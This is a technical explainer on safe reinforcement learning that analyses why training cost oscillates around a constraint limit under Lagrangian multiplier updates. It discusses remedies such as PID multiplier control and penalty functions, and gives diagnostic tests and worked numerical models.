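# Penalty schedules in safe reinforcement learning: why policies oscillate near a constraint limit and how incremental penalties damp the oscillation

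## The training problem and the two ways to enforce a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for things the program should avoid, and sets a limit on it. Training must then raise the reward while keeping the cost under the limit. These aims usually conflict, and when the cost gets near the limit, it often swings above and below it instead of settling. Training usually holds the cost down with a penalty, and whether the swings die out depends a good deal on how that penalty rises and falls.

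*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced PointGoal1, a small task with all the parts of this problem. A simple simulated robot moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It earns reward for approaching a goal and for reaching it, and then a new goal appears somewhere else. The floor also holds hazards, circles that the robot can drive through, and each step inside one costs 1. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, the robot can be in hazards for at most 2.5% of its steps on average. Since hazards often lie on the way to the goal, a robot trained only to maximize reward will drive through them.

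PointGoal1 is part of the Safety Gym benchmark suite. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended that suite, adding velocity tasks in which a simulated walking or hopping body earns reward for moving fast but must stay within a speed limit. According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), Bullet Safety Gym is a variant of Safety Gym that uses another physics engine, PyBullet, and has more robots and tasks. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a library that implements dozens of safe training algorithms.

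### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into probabilities for its possible actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ. The return J_R(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode under that policy, and the cost J_C(π) is the expected sum of cost signals. A constrained Markov decision process puts these together: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. The problem is to find

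maximum over π of J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The violation is x = J_C(π) − d. If the limit d is 25, a robot with an expected cost of 30 has x = 5, and one with an expected cost of 20 has x = −5, which puts it 5 below the limit.

The limit applies to average cost, so a policy whose episodes have a cost of 0 half the time and 50 the other half satisfies a limit of 25, though whoever set the limit may not have intended that. Many papers also discount both the reward and cost sums by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stayed in a hazard forever at a cost of 1 per step would accumulate a discounted cost of only 100, so a limit of 25 on that sum is much looser than it looks. Ray and colleagues apply the limit to the undiscounted episode total.

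Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. First, nobody can work out beforehand which multiple will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, even a multiple that is right for the finished policy does not ensure that the policies during training respect the limit.

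### How PPO changes a policy

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) calls proximal policy optimization (PPO) the most widely used base for Lagrangian methods, one of the two families described below. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between running the current policy to collect data and using that data to adjust it.

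To determine which actions to encourage, PPO compares their results with a baseline, because a good score after a left turn means little if the robot would have scored as well anyway. The baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the future reward from each state. The *advantage* of an action is roughly the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction, so a positive advantage means the action went better than usual for that state.

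The obvious next step is to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but doing this hard on one batch of data can wreck the policy. Let w be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so that w starts at 1. For each recorded action with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds w inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. In words, the update gains from making a good action up to 20% more likely, or a bad one up to 20% less likely, and gains nothing from going further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all. Clipping isn't a wall, though. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial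 page, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and its implementation stops an update early when that happens.

Each update changes the policy only modestly, so even a well-chosen penalty may need several updates to bring the cost down.

The cost J_C is also hard to measure, because the only way to estimate it is to run the policy and count. Ray and colleagues trained on batches of 30,000 steps, which is 30 episodes. Suppose that single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, which is plausible if many episodes miss the hazards and a few go badly. The batch average then has a standard error of 30/√30, about 5.5, so a policy with a true cost of 25 will quite often produce a batch average near 20 or 30. The estimate also describes only the policy that collected the batch, and the update then changes that policy.

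### Learning a multiplier

Lagrangian methods fold the limit into the objective:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. While the robot breaks the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises and cost weighs more in the next policy update. While there is a margin, λ falls, if necessary to zero. PPO-Lagrangian is this idea on top of PPO. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the loop in a form that covers it:

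1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the episode costs to estimate J_C, and subtract d to get the violation x.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K_I x). The gain K_I sets how strongly λ responds, and the max stops λ from going negative, which would pay the robot for entering hazards.
4. Compute two advantages for each recorded action, A_R from a reward critic and A_C from a separate cost critic, and combine them as (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
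5. Make several passes of PPO's clipped update with the combined advantage.
6. Update both critics, discard the batch and start again.

A run of 10 million steps, the length Ray and colleagues used for this robot, goes round the loop about 330 times.

The division by 1 + λ in step 4 keeps the size of the policy update steady. Stooke and colleagues point out that without it, a large λ can change the parameters enough to destabilise learning. The best policy for any given λ stays the same, because dividing the whole objective by a positive number doesn't move its maximum. The divided objective is a weighted average, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost, so the two count equally at λ = 1 and cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9.

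The size of the update in step 3 depends on the optimiser as well as the learning rate. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another algorithm library, uses a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. With the formula in step 3, λ would jump to 0.876. But SafePO passes the violation through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the violation, so λ rises only to about 0.036. Before copying a multiplier's learning rate from one codebase to another, it helps to check which update rule it belongs to.

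The order of the steps varies too. In OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the explanatory text puts the multiplier update after the policy update, while the outline of the code puts it before, as above. If the multiplier update comes second, each policy update uses a multiplier one batch older. According to the same guide, a large starting λ or a large learning rate tends to reduce reward, while small ones tend to let the robot break the limit.

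### What the right multiplier measures

There is a multiplier λ* for which the optimal expected cost is exactly the limit d. Let R(C) be the best return any policy can achieve at expected cost C. For a fixed λ, training maximises R(C) − λ(C − d) over C, and at a smooth maximum the derivative is zero, so dR/dC = λ. For the maximum to fall at C = d, λ must equal the slope of R(C) there. λ* is therefore the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost. If λ is below λ*, the robot does better by spending more time in hazards than the limit allows. If λ is above λ*, it gives up return to keep its cost below the limit.

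Spoor and colleagues have numbers for this on Safety-Gymnasium's version of PointGoal1. With a fixed multiplier picked for a limit of 10, their policies averaged a return of 5.8 at a cost of 8.5. With one picked for a limit of 25, they averaged 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. That is 18 units of return for 17 units of cost, or a slope of a little over 1 across the stretch. The slope at 25 itself is probably lower, because the frontier flattens as the limit loosens. (Their own λ values are not directly comparable with this slope, since they rescale the cost gradient to match the reward gradient in size.)

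λ* is thus not a property of the algorithm. It changes with the task and with the limit, and if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, λ* goes up tenfold although the best policy is the same as before. One can find it by brute force: Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers, with ten random seeds each, on every one of eight tasks. At roughly 23 processor-core hours per run, that comes to some 5,750 core-hours per task, which explains why most people let the training loop look for λ* instead.

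### Adding a fixed penalty

The other family skips the search. A penalty method picks a function φ of the violation in advance and adds it to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −J_R(π) + κ φ(x).

The penalty coefficient κ is fixed, and φ grows with the violation. Penalty functions differ in shape, mainly in whether they start at the limit or before it. Ji and colleagues, in their catalogue of OmniSafe's algorithms, classify interior-point policy optimization (IPO) and penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) as penalty-function methods. They place PPO-Lagrangian among the "primal-dual" methods, which learn a multiplier.

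The two families differ in what sets the weight on cost at a given moment. In a Lagrangian method the weight is λ, which step 3 builds up from past violations, so it can still be high after the robot has come back under the limit. In a penalty method it is κφ′(x), the slope of the penalty at the current violation, and past violations affect it only through any smoothing in the cost estimate. By the same reasoning as before, training with a smooth penalty settles where κφ′(x) equals the slope of the frontier. That point lies exactly on the limit only if κφ′(0) = λ*, so choosing κ amounts to guessing λ*.

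Another option, constrained policy optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem at every update and calculates the penalty from scratch each time. It did badly at keeping to the cost limit in the original Safety Gym comparison. Across 18 tasks, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, Ray and colleagues measured a final violation of 0.593 for CPO and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. But PPO-Lagrangian also had a lower return, 0.24 against CPO's 0.784. They had tuned each algorithm by hand and didn't claim to have found its best settings.

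### Two meanings of "penalty schedule"

The term "penalty schedule" has two meanings. A schedule over the violation specifies, for each level of cost, how strongly the penalty pushes the policy to reduce it. An incremental penalty is a schedule of this kind, with a push that starts inside the limit and grows smoothly as the cost rises. A schedule over training time changes κ or the cost limit d as training goes on, for instance by starting with a loose limit and tightening it.

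Suppose the robot's cost is 30 at the 100th update and 30 again at the 300th. An incremental penalty with a fixed κ pulls equally hard both times. A time schedule that raises κ pulls harder the second time, even though the cost is the same. A method can use both, but then a steadier cost curve doesn't show which one steadied it. The learned multiplier λ fits neither description. It changes over training in response to measured costs rather than on a set schedule, so it could be higher or lower at the 300th update than at the 100th.

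## Finding out why the cost swings around the limit

When a PPO-Lagrangian run oscillates, the cost and the multiplier λ usually rise and fall with the same period, but λ lags behind. Stooke and colleagues plotted both for DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task for a four-legged robot, with a cost limit of 200. Both oscillated throughout training, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, the cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and took a long time to come back. Several mechanisms can cause this, and a change that reduces one can worsen another, so it helps to identify the mechanism before changing the settings.

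### The multiplier adds up past violations

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all violations so far. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes how this makes the cost oscillate. After a long violation, λ is still large when the cost gets back to the limit, so training pushes the cost well below it. While the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks until the penalty is too weak, and the cost rises above the limit again.

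The sum also means that if λ starts at 0 and climbs to λ*, the violations along the way must add up to λ*/K_I. With λ* = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the total is 100, which could be 10 above the limit for ten iterations (passes through the loop) or 1 above it for a hundred. No change to the policy update avoids these violations, but a better starting value for λ does.

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the motion that results, and Stooke and colleagues restated it for safe reinforcement learning. Treat training as continuous, with a prime for the rate of change per iteration. Let f be the loss without the constraint, which here is minus the return, and let x(θ) be the violation as a function of the policy's parameters. Gradient descent on the policy and the multiplier rule are then

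θ′ = −∇f − λ∇x

λ′ = K_I x.

Now differentiate the first line with respect to time. Since λ changes too, one of the new terms is −λ′∇x, and by the second line this equals −K_I x∇x. Collecting everything on one side gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I x∇x = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²x.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which always pulls towards x = 0, and Aθ′ is the friction. Platt and Barr define the energy as ½|θ′|² + ½K_I x², the energy of the motion plus the energy stored in the spring. Its rate of change is −θ′·Aθ′. If A is positive definite, meaning that the combined loss curves upwards in every direction, any motion loses energy and the swings die out. Without that curvature, they may go on forever. Platt and Barr saw this when they tried to recover a grid of zeros and ones from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so it had no curvature of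 its own, and the method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on the violation.

So the friction comes from the curvature of the problem and the stiffness of the spring from K_I. A one-variable model makes this concrete. Suppose the policy moves along the frontier R(C) of return against cost, at a speed proportional to the gap between the frontier's slope and λ. The slope is λ* at the limit and falls a little as cost rises, because the frontier bends. That gives

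x′ = a(λ* − λ) − bx

λ′ = K_I x,

where a is how fast the cost responds to the multiplier and b is the pull from the bend. Combining the two lines as before gives x″ + bx′ + aK_I x = 0.

If a = 1, b = 0.02 and K_I = 0.01, the oscillation advances by √(aK_I) = 0.1 radians per iteration, so a full cycle takes 2π/0.1, or about 63 iterations. The damping ratio, b/(2√(aK_I)), is 0.1; at a ratio of 1, the cost would not oscillate. Each peak is about 73% as far from the limit as the previous peak on the other side.

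The quarter-cycle lag follows from the second line. λ grows while x is positive, so it peaks when the cost crosses the limit on its way down, about 16 iterations after the cost peaked. By then λ should already be falling. Stooke and colleagues recognised this 90-degree phase shift in their plot as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error.

The model also predicts the first overshoot. An untrained robot that hardly moves may start with a cost below the limit, so λ is still 0 when the cost first reaches the limit. The cost is then rising at a rate of aλ*. Without friction, it would peak at x = λ*√(a/K_I), which is 10λ* here. With friction, it peaks at 8.6λ*, which is a cost of nearly 34 for λ* = 1 and a limit of 25. λ rises to 1.73 times its proper value before it starts to fall.

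Changing only K_I gives the following:

| K_I | Full cycle, in iterations | Share of each half-swing that the next one keeps | First overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | no oscillation | – | 37λ* |
| 0.0025 | 128 | 53% | 15λ* |
| 0.01 | 63 | 73% | 8.6λ* |
| 0.04 | 31 | 85% | 4.6λ* |

A larger K_I makes the swings smaller and faster, but their size drops by a smaller proportion from one swing to the next. In all three rows that oscillate, the swings take about 69 iterations to halve in size, because the halving time depends only on b. Platt and Barr found a worse result in their setting, where a stronger constraint made the oscillation faster and also slowed convergence.

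Stooke and colleagues saw the first half of this pattern on DoggoGoal2, another task for the same robot. As they raised K_I, the cost swings got shorter and smaller and finally disappeared, but the return also fell. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, the multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, swung from one extreme to the other and left the policy little chance to learn from reward.

Sohrabi and colleagues got the same oscillations without a robot or random episodes, by training a hard-margin support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes of data points. They tuned a wide range of standard optimisers for the multipliers, but the multipliers still failed to converge, so a more sophisticated optimiser for λ is not an obvious solution. With Adam, the effective K_I is roughly the learning rate divided by the typical size of recent violations, so SafePO's rate of 0.035 with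 violations of around 10 corresponds to a K_I of 0.0035.

In the model, the swing shrinks to 4% of its initial size after about 330 iterations, which is the length of a 10-million-step PointGoal1 run. If a real run is still swinging at full size at the end, something the model leaves out must be cancelling the damping or driving the oscillation.

The cost may swing because λ* itself moves. As the robot gets better at its task, the return it can gain per unit of cost changes, and λ has to follow. In the model, if λ* rises by 0.01 per iteration, λ can keep up only if the cost stays 1 above the limit. A sudden change in λ*, for instance when the robot finds a shortcut through the hazards, starts a new swing.

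### Late and noisy cost measurements

Suppose λ responds to the violation from τ iterations ago instead of the current one. For a short delay, that older value is about x − τx′. Substituting it into the model reduces the friction from b to b − aK_Iτ. With the numbers above, b is 0.02 and each iteration of delay subtracts 0.01, so a delay of two iterations removes all the friction and a longer delay makes the swings grow.

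A moving average of the cost over the last five batches has an average age of two batches, so smoothing the curve that feeds the multiplier can add enough delay to keep a run oscillating. Updating the policy before the multiplier causes a delay of one iteration. Each half-swing is then 85% as large as the one before, instead of 73%, and at K_I = 0.04 the swings grow. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend updating the multiplier first and using its new value immediately in the policy update. This requires no extra computation, and they cite earlier proofs that on some simple problems this order keeps the values bounded while simultaneous updates diverge.

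Noise, by contrast, pushes λ in the model around at random. With the standard error of 5.5 estimated earlier, it keeps the true cost swinging indefinitely, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The logged cost has a standard deviation of about 6 because it also includes the measurement error. Most of what looks like instability in such a log is therefore measurement error, and the policy itself changes little. Running one frozen policy for ten more batches tests this. If the batch averages scatter as much as the log does, the swings in the log come from measurement error and not from changes in the policy.

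(The model also says that noise-driven swings grow with K_I, whereas Stooke and colleagues' cost curves got calmer. Their division by 1 + λ, which the model leaves out, caps the push from a large λ. The model is best trusted for moderate swings around λ*.)

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the oscillation to the start of training. The first policies are often far above the cost limit, and forcing λ to close that gap at once leads to abrupt updates, which amplify the noise into sharp cost spikes and repeated violations.

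The floor at zero causes another delay. λ falls while the cost is below the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC* that reward then dominates the update and can push the policy back over the limit. If λ has reached zero by then, it has to climb all the way to λ* again, and the cost overshoots as it did the first time. In a training log, this appears as flat stretches of λ = 0, each followed by a cost spike of about the same height.

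Some methods reset λ to zero as soon as the policy satisfies the constraint, to avoid pushing the cost lower than necessary. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noisy estimates can make the cost appear to be below the limit when it isn't. If the true cost were 3 above the limit and the standard error were 5.5, about three in ten batches would give an estimate below the limit and trigger a reset.

An inaccurate cost critic can also cause problems, mostly in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies. Many of these methods also update λ with the critic's prediction instead of counted costs. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same cost estimate then drives both the policy and the multiplier, and they found that this estimate was significantly too low. One likely reason is that the policy update looks for actions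 with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low by mistake. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as the main source of violations during training, for methods with and without a multiplier.

This kind of bias shifts the cost more than it makes the cost swing. If the critic's predictions are 5 too low, λ settles when the critic predicts 25 and the true cost is 30. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average gap between the critic's predictions and the costs measured in the current round of training. They call the correction a heuristic because the predictions and the measured costs are averaged over different states. PPO-Lagrangian as described above updates λ using the costs of whole episodes, so a constant error in its critic does not move the limit.

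### When the best policy is a mixture

Suppose training can reach only two policies, and the cost limit is 25. Policy A has a return of 10, but its cost of 40 breaks the limit. Policy B stays within the limit with a cost of 10, but its return is only 4. Using each policy for half of the episodes gives the highest average return within the limit, 7, at an average cost of exactly 25.

In the Lagrangian, A scores 10 − 15λ and B scores 4 + 15λ. They tie at λ* = 0.2, with A scoring higher below that value and B above it. If a learner fully re-optimises its policy whenever λ changes, with K_I = 0.001 and λ at 0.195, it picks A. The violation is 15, so λ rises to 0.21. The learner then picks B, the violation is −15, and λ returns to 0.195. The cost alternates between 40 and 10 for as long as training lasts. The average cost is 25 and the average return is 7, so the learner reaches the optimum on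 average, but A exceeds the cost limit and B returns only 4.

A smaller K_I narrows the band in which λ moves, but the cost still jumps by 30. Fixing λ at exactly 0.2 doesn't help either, because A, B and every mixture of them then score 7, so the score doesn't favour the mixture that meets the limit. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) discusses this as the "scalarization fallacy". Any problem with a single fixed reward has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained problem may need randomness, in which case finding the right weights isn't enough to find the right policy.

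*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer places and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle one. From an outer place it can stay or go to the middle, and from the middle it must go to one of the outer ones. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by flipping a coin at every step. With a multiplier on each outer place, no choice of multipliers makes the coin flip the only best policy. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the middle at every chance. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays in that outer place forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good.

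When the policy and multiplier were both updated gradually in training on this example, the policy kept switching. It also switched after a long delay, because it had to relearn its behaviour first. In a training run of 400,000 ten-step rollouts, one multiplier passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about rollout 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, which made the next violation larger.

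An *iterate* is the policy and multiplier after a given update. Training has *average-iterate convergence* if the average of all iterates so far approaches the optimum as training continues, and *last-iterate convergence* if the current iterate does. For Lagrangian training with ordinary gradient steps, the standard guarantees cover only the average. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game in which one player picks u to minimise the product uv and the other picks v to maximise it. The solution is (0, 0), but each gradient step runs at right angles to the direction of the solution, so simultaneous steps spiral outwards. The average of the points still converges to the solution. This game is the one-variable model with b = 0. Because b comes from the frontier's bend, it is also 0 on a straight frontier, such as the line with slope 0.2 between A and B.

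Using the average policy means mixing the behaviour of the policies, and averaging two networks' weights does not in general do that. In a two-state test problem, Moskovitz and colleagues found that averaging worked when the policy was a plain table of probabilities and failed when it was a network. The alternative is to store every policy and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. In the example above, half of the draws would be policy A, with a cost of 40. In practice people deploy the last policy, which lacks the average's guarantee. Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for their own method, but only for tables and one simple class of parametric policies, and they support it with experiments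 for larger networks.

It is less clear how often a mixture is the best answer in robot tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its height. With an ordinary multiplier, the walker alternated between walking upright and lying on the ground. Their method found a kneeling walk that earned reward and kept to the limit, so a good single policy existed and the ordinary run kept swinging past it. They also noticed that one popular benchmark uses extreme limits, apparently to avoid oscillation. When the limit is close to the lowest or highest possible value, either reward or the constraint dominates, and the policy has little to alternate between. A method can therefore look stable on such a benchmark and still oscillate when the limit is in the middle of the range.

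The walker's swings did not show in the curve averaged over several training runs, because separate runs swing out of step and averaging cancels most of the movement. If eight runs each swing by 15 either way with random timing, each has a standard deviation of about 11, but their average has one of about 4. The signs in this section are therefore reliable only when read from single runs.

### A kink in the penalty

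A fixed penalty doesn't depend on past costs, so it cannot produce the slow swings that a multiplier can cause. It can still make the cost chatter around the limit. For example, if the penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises linearly with slope κ, the pressure to reduce cost jumps from zero to full strength as soon as the cost exceeds the limit.

In the one-variable model without the bend, let a = 1, λ* = 1 and κ = 5. The cost then rises by 1 per update when it is below the limit and falls by 4 when it is above. Starting from 25.5, the cost goes to 21.5, 22.5, 23.5, 24.5 and back to 25.5, repeating this cycle every five updates. The average is 23.5, which is below the limit, so the policy also gives up some return. Halving the policy's step size halves the height of this sawtooth, whereas the multiplier's first overshoot shrinks only with the square root of a.

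Noise in the cost estimate smooths out the effect of the kink. With a standard error of 5.5, a policy somewhat under the limit still gets the full pull in some batches and none in others, so the average pull rises smoothly with the true cost. In the example, it balances the reward when the true cost is about 4.6 below the limit. The cost then jitters randomly instead of following a regular sawtooth, but the margin below the limit is larger.

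Evidence suggests that a kink does little harm compared with a multiplier. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that combines this kind of penalty, with κ = 5, with a step that corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. They compared it with Lagrangian and other methods on six tasks and reported smaller oscillations, which they attributed partly to a loss that doesn't change during training. They also tested the penalty alone on a task where a four-legged robot must respect a speed limit. The robot broke the limit in 5 ± 2.7% of its steps, against 27 ± 14% with the Lagrangian method.

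Those margins measure how far apart separate runs ended up, so they are weak evidence about swings within a run. The penalty also worked differently from the one in the example. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the critic's prediction for each state, and at any time some states are over the threshold and others are not. The penalty's total pull on the policy therefore changes much more smoothly than if it switched on or off for the whole batch at once. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a kinked penalty must be less steady than a learned multiplier, since the chatter it causes, though real, may be small.

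### A steep cost surface

PPO's clipping restrains changes in the action probabilities, but not in the cost. Making a left turn 20% more likely may add no cost in open space but a lot in a narrow gap between two hazards.

When a small step goes straight downhill, the cost falls by the length of the step times the steepness of the cost surface, so the shortest step back to the limit has length x/|∇x|, where x is the violation and |∇x| is the steepness. If the violation is 5 and an ordinary update has length 0.1, a steepness of 50 brings the cost exactly to the limit. At a steepness of 200 the cost drops by 20 and ends up 15 below the limit, and at 10 it drops by only 1. A method that corrects a violation of 5 with the same size of update everywhere will overshoot in steep places and correct slowly in flat ones. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) therefore scales the correction by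 the steepness.

A toy problem in two dimensions illustrates the overshoot, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it is common. It should be easy to recognise, because the cost jumps within a single update even though λ has barely moved and the policy has changed no more than usual. PPO implementations generally log the policy change as the KL divergence, a measure of how different the new action probabilities are from the old. Steepness also makes the slow swings larger. In the oscillator equation, the spring term contains ∇x, and its effect on the cost contains ∇x again, so doubling the steepness multiplies a by four and doubles the first overshoot.

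### Matching the log to a cause

Several of these causes can be present in one run. The tests below change one thing at a time. They work best when started from a saved checkpoint, with each run plotted separately.

| Cause | Sign in the log | First test |
|---|---|---|
| λ adds up past violations | Smooth, regular swings, with λ a quarter-cycle behind the cost | Multiply K_I by four: the period should halve |
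| Late cost measurement | Regular swings that keep their size or grow | Feed λ only the newest batch, and update it before the policy |
| Noisy cost measurement | Irregular scatter without a clear period | Run ten more batches with a frozen policy and compare the scatter |
| Biased cost critic | Cost levels off at the wrong height | Compare the critic's prediction with counted costs |
| λ starts from zero | Flat stretches of λ = 0, each followed by a cost spike | Put a small floor under λ |
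| Best policy is a mixture | Cost jumps between two levels while λ stays in a narrow band | Divide K_I by ten: the two levels should stay where they are |
| Kink in the penalty | Sawtooth lasting a few updates, with no multiplier in use | Halve the policy's step size: the sawtooth should halve |
| Steep cost surface | Cost jumps in one update while λ barely moves | Plot each change in cost against the KL divergence of that update |

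## Damping the multiplier

When λ trails the cost by a quarter-cycle, the first remedy to try is keeping PPO-Lagrangian and changing only the rule for λ. The ordinary rule responds only to the sum of past violations. PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a widely used technique in control engineering, also responds to the current violation and its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied it to learned multipliers in 2020.

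### The PID update

Once per iteration, after measuring the average episode cost J_C, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the violation: x ← J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last iteration: ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev).
3. Add the violation to the running sum: I ← max(0, I + x).
4. Set the multiplier: λ ← max(0, K_P x + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store the cost for next time: J_prev ← J_C.

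With K_P and K_D set to zero, this is the ordinary multiplier. The floor in line 3 keeps the sum from going negative during a long spell under the limit. Otherwise, later violations would have to cancel the negative sum before λ could rise. Line 2 counts only increases in cost, so the derivative term resists rising costs without slowing their fall. Because J_prev starts at 0, an initial cost of 60 counts as a sudden jump of 60 unless the code skips the derivative in the first iteration.

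In the one-variable model, λ now changes at the rate K_I x + K_P x′, and the equation of motion becomes

x″ + (b + aK_P)x′ + aK_I x = 0.

The proportional gain K_P adds damping without changing the stiffness. With the earlier numbers (a = 1, b = 0.02, K_I = 0.01), the damping ratio is (0.02 + K_P)/0.2. Setting K_P = 0.18 raises it from 0.1 to 1, and the cost then returns to the limit without dropping below it. The first overshoot shrinks from 8.6λ* to 3.7λ*, and λ peaks at 1.08λ* instead of 1.73λ*. The oscillation is damped because K_P x shrinks as the cost comes down, so λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit.

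The proportional term alone cannot hold the model at the limit. With K_I = 0, λ is positive only while there is a violation, so the model settles 5λ* above the limit. Only the running sum can keep λ at λ* when the violation is zero.

The proportional term also adds damping in the full oscillator equation. Stooke and colleagues show that it changes the friction matrix from A to A + K_P∇x∇xᵀ, where ∇x∇xᵀ is the outer product of the cost gradient with itself. The added matrix removes energy at the rate K_P(x′)², which is never negative, so it cannot amplify an oscillation. It has no effect on policy changes that leave the cost unchanged.

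The derivative term behaves more like extra mass than friction. While the cost rises, the term multiplies x″ by 1 + aK_D. With K_D = 3 and no proportional term, the cost approaches the limit at a quarter of the speed, and the first overshoot falls from 8.6λ* to 4.6λ*. But adding mass without adding friction lowers the damping ratio, so the later swings die out no faster. In their derivation, Stooke and colleagues find that the derivative term weakens both the damping and the spring, and they warn that it may be prone to instability.

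### What the 2020 experiments found

The main experiment used DoggoGoal2 with a cost limit of 50. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, testing each value with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. With either positive K_P, most oscillations became too small to distinguish from noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. The range between these values was wide enough that K_I needed little tuning to achieve both.

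The summed violation measures safety during training as a single number, so it can be used to compare settings. It adds up max(0, x) over all iterations, where x is the cost minus the limit, so iterations below the limit don't offset violations. In the one-variable model, the oscillation at K_P = 0 produces a summed violation of about 370λ*, and raising K_P to 0.18 reduces it to 100λ*. Reducing it further requires a larger K_I or a better starting value for the multiplier, because the violations on the way to λ* must add up to λ*/K_I.

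Runs with a proportional term achieved combinations of high final return and low summed violation that no value of K_I achieved alone, with each result averaged over four runs. Adding the term also reduced the summed violation on PointGoal1, on DoggoButton1 and on CarButton1, where a wheeled robot presses buttons, again for K_I below 0.1. At higher values of K_I, the fast-moving sum dominated and K_P made little difference.

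Four runs per point is not many, but the same pattern across four tasks and many values of K_I is better evidence than one well-chosen setting would be. The measure has two weaknesses. A policy that stays far below the limit scores perfectly, so the return has to be plotted beside it. The measure also includes measurement error, because Stooke and colleagues computed it from the training batches. With a standard error of 5.5, a policy whose true cost equals the limit still adds about 2.2 per iteration, or more than 700 over 330 iterations. Error of that size can hide differences between good settings.

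A proportional term also avoids the large swings in the multiplier that reduced return on DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.1. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the relative weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), stayed fairly steady despite the noise, so the policy could learn from reward at every iteration. The cost curves looked flat in both cases, so a flat cost curve is weak evidence that the multiplier is stable, and λ is worth plotting too.

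The derivative term had the effect the model predicts. On DoggoButton1 it removed the overshoot, both with and without a proportional term, and the cost climbed more slowly towards the limit. When the limit on PointGoal1 was raised from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and overshoot less. A slower rise in cost is useful if someone is monitoring the training and may need to step in.

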